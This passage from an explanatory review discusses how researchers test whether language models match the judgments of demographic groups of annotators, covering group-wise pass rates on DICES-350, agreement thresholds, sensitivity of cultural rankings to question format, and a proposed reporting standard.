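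### A model that copies the smaller group

Omar and colleagues ran their own version of the test with an artificial model. They simulated ten annotators in two groups, split anywhere from nine and one to five and five, and gave each group its own correct label for every item. The model followed the larger group, the smaller group, an equal mixture of the two, or a mixture weighted by group size.

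The model that followed the larger group passed at high rates, sometimes even when it made somewhat more errors than people. When the larger group dominated, the model that followed the smaller group rarely passed, even if it made fewer errors than people. The gap in pass rates closed as the groups approached equal size. Omar and colleagues consider this correct for a test of annotators' shared judgment, but recommend testing each group separately when the goal is to represent different perspectives.

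Omar and colleagues did this on DICES-350, using 13 overlapping groups defined by age, education, gender and race. With all the annotators pooled, four models passed: two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra), Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 3 12B. Only Gemma passed in all 13 groups. Gemini and Terra failed only among the 22 Latinx annotators, while Luna failed in three groups, including that one. The researchers conclude that testing by group exposes misalignment that pooling hides, although every failing result was only slightly below zero.

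### Misalignment or too little data?

Gemini and Terra passed the test with the 16 multiracial annotators and with an education group of seven, so the small number of Latinx annotators doesn't explain the failures by itself. Each sample uses three labels per conversation regardless of the group's size, so the test's precision depends mainly on the number of conversations.

A better explanation may be that the test is hardest to pass in this group. Latinx annotators agreed with one another more than any other group did, which gave them the smallest margin. Omar and colleagues derive a formula for how replacing a label changes agreement, which is exact when the model uses each label as often as the group does. With three labels per item, it implies that a model can pass only if

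agreement with individual members > human agreement − 0.15 × (1 − human agreement)

The last column of this table shows the result for several groups:

| Group | Annotators | Human agreement | Margin | Agreement the model needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 123 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.08 |
| Latinx | 22 | 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.14 |
| Black | 29 | 0.24 | 0.076 | 0.13 |
| Multiracial | 16 | 0.18 | 0.082 | 0.06 |
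| Asian | 26 | 0.17 | 0.083 | 0.05 |
| White | 30 | 0.14 | 0.086 | 0.01 |

With enough data, a model whose agreement with individual annotators was 0.13 in all 13 groups would fail the test only among Latinx annotators. The pooled results suggest that the models were close to this level. By the same formula, agreement with individual annotators was about 0.11 for Gemini and 0.14 for Terra when they reasoned before answering. These estimates are rough because the group tests used each model's best prompt, which may not have been the reasoning prompt. Both models also passed among Black annotators, where the requirement is nearly as high, so there may still be some real difference for Latinx annotators.

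Passes are also hard to interpret. A model could pass for White annotators with agreement barely above chance. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, but 8 of the 13 groups fall below that. Gemma's lack of failures is therefore weaker evidence of broad alignment than it appears.

A good model can also fail by chance. In the simulations, a model that made fewer errors than people passed 98 percent of the time with 200 items. At that rate, it would pass all 13 independent tests only 77 percent of the time. The groups overlap, so the tests aren't independent and the real figure is different, but Omar and colleagues themselves advise researchers to account for the number of tests. They also resample conversations and labels but never the people in a group, so their results don't include the uncertainty about how 22 other Latinx annotators would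 have judged these conversations.

Researchers could apply the shuffling test here by drawing 22 annotators at random from the whole pool many times and recording how often each model fails. If random groups with similar internal agreement fail about as often, researchers would have no reason to attribute the result to Latinx annotators' views. Rerunning the test without unreliable annotators would also help. Omar and colleagues used all 123 annotators, whereas Movva and colleagues removed 11 who disagreed with the majority more than 80 percent of the time. Some of those 11 had given nearly every conversation the same rating.

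So the failures are weak evidence that these models are misaligned with Latinx annotators in particular. They do show that the models had not been proved adequate substitutes for a Latinx annotator by this standard, and it is reasonable to require that proof before replacing one.

### Rankings that disappear when the question changes

All these tests rely on the model's answers, which can change with the question format. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They reversed the order of the options, or had the models reply with the text of an option instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries, so a change in formatting could matter more than the difference between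 two typical countries.

Khan and colleagues' clearest example concerns an earlier finding that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. They had the model compare lives in 11 countries, two at a time. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, it favored some countries. When they added a neutral midpoint, it chose "no preference" every time. A neutral option may hide a weak preference, so this doesn't prove that GPT-4o has none. But a ranking that appears only when the model has to choose a side is poor evidence of a stable ranking.

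Khan and colleagues also tested whether a few cultural dimensions, such as individualism, are enough to show which countries are similar. They grouped 65 countries using all six dimensions of a well-known framework, and then using fewer. With only one or two dimensions, the groupings were close to random, both for people's answers and for models imitating each country. This supports splitting items by topic before trusting a ranking. The result for models is harder to interpret because each of the five models imitated a different set of 13 countries, so differences between models could be mistaken for differences between countries.

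Even when steered toward particular countries with optimized prompts, the models gave answers that were on average 1.94 times as far from real countries' answers as those countries' answers were from one another. Part of this gap is probably artificial, because a country's result is an average over many people, while a model running with no randomness gives nearly the same answer each time. A single person's answers would also be far from most national averages.

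Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their methods in advance, so that they can't choose the format that gives the most striking result. They also suggest red-teaming, in which people try to overturn a finding by changing the evaluation. To test a group ranking, researchers could reverse the order of the answer options, add a neutral answer and reword the prompt, then report how often the same group still comes first.

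### What a study should report

Wu and Bodhwani end their discussion of evaluation with a minimum reporting standard. It is meant for studies of whether models represent diverse views, but it applies equally well to default alignment. A study should state:

- what it claims about the model, such as matching a group's distribution of answers or following a prompt to imitate the group
- whose judgments it uses as the reference, and how the researchers recruited or sampled those people
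- how it collected the human judgments and the answers that people could choose from
- how it obtained the model's answers or probabilities
- which metric tests the claim
- how many people are in each subgroup, and how uncertain each subgroup's result is, alongside the overall score

They add that human percentages are estimates, so the uncertainty in the final score should include their sampling error. They also advise against reporting a distance for a small group without the number of respondents. Where possible, researchers should check whether their conclusions hold under other reasonable ways of weighting or grouping the respondents.

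The standard would help readers recognize many weak rankings, since they could see that a group had one rater per text or that the gap was smaller than its uncertainty. But a study could meet every requirement and still use a measure that fails to identify an artificial copy of a group. Researchers who claim to have found the group closest to a model should therefore also report how often their measure finds the right group when they know the answer.
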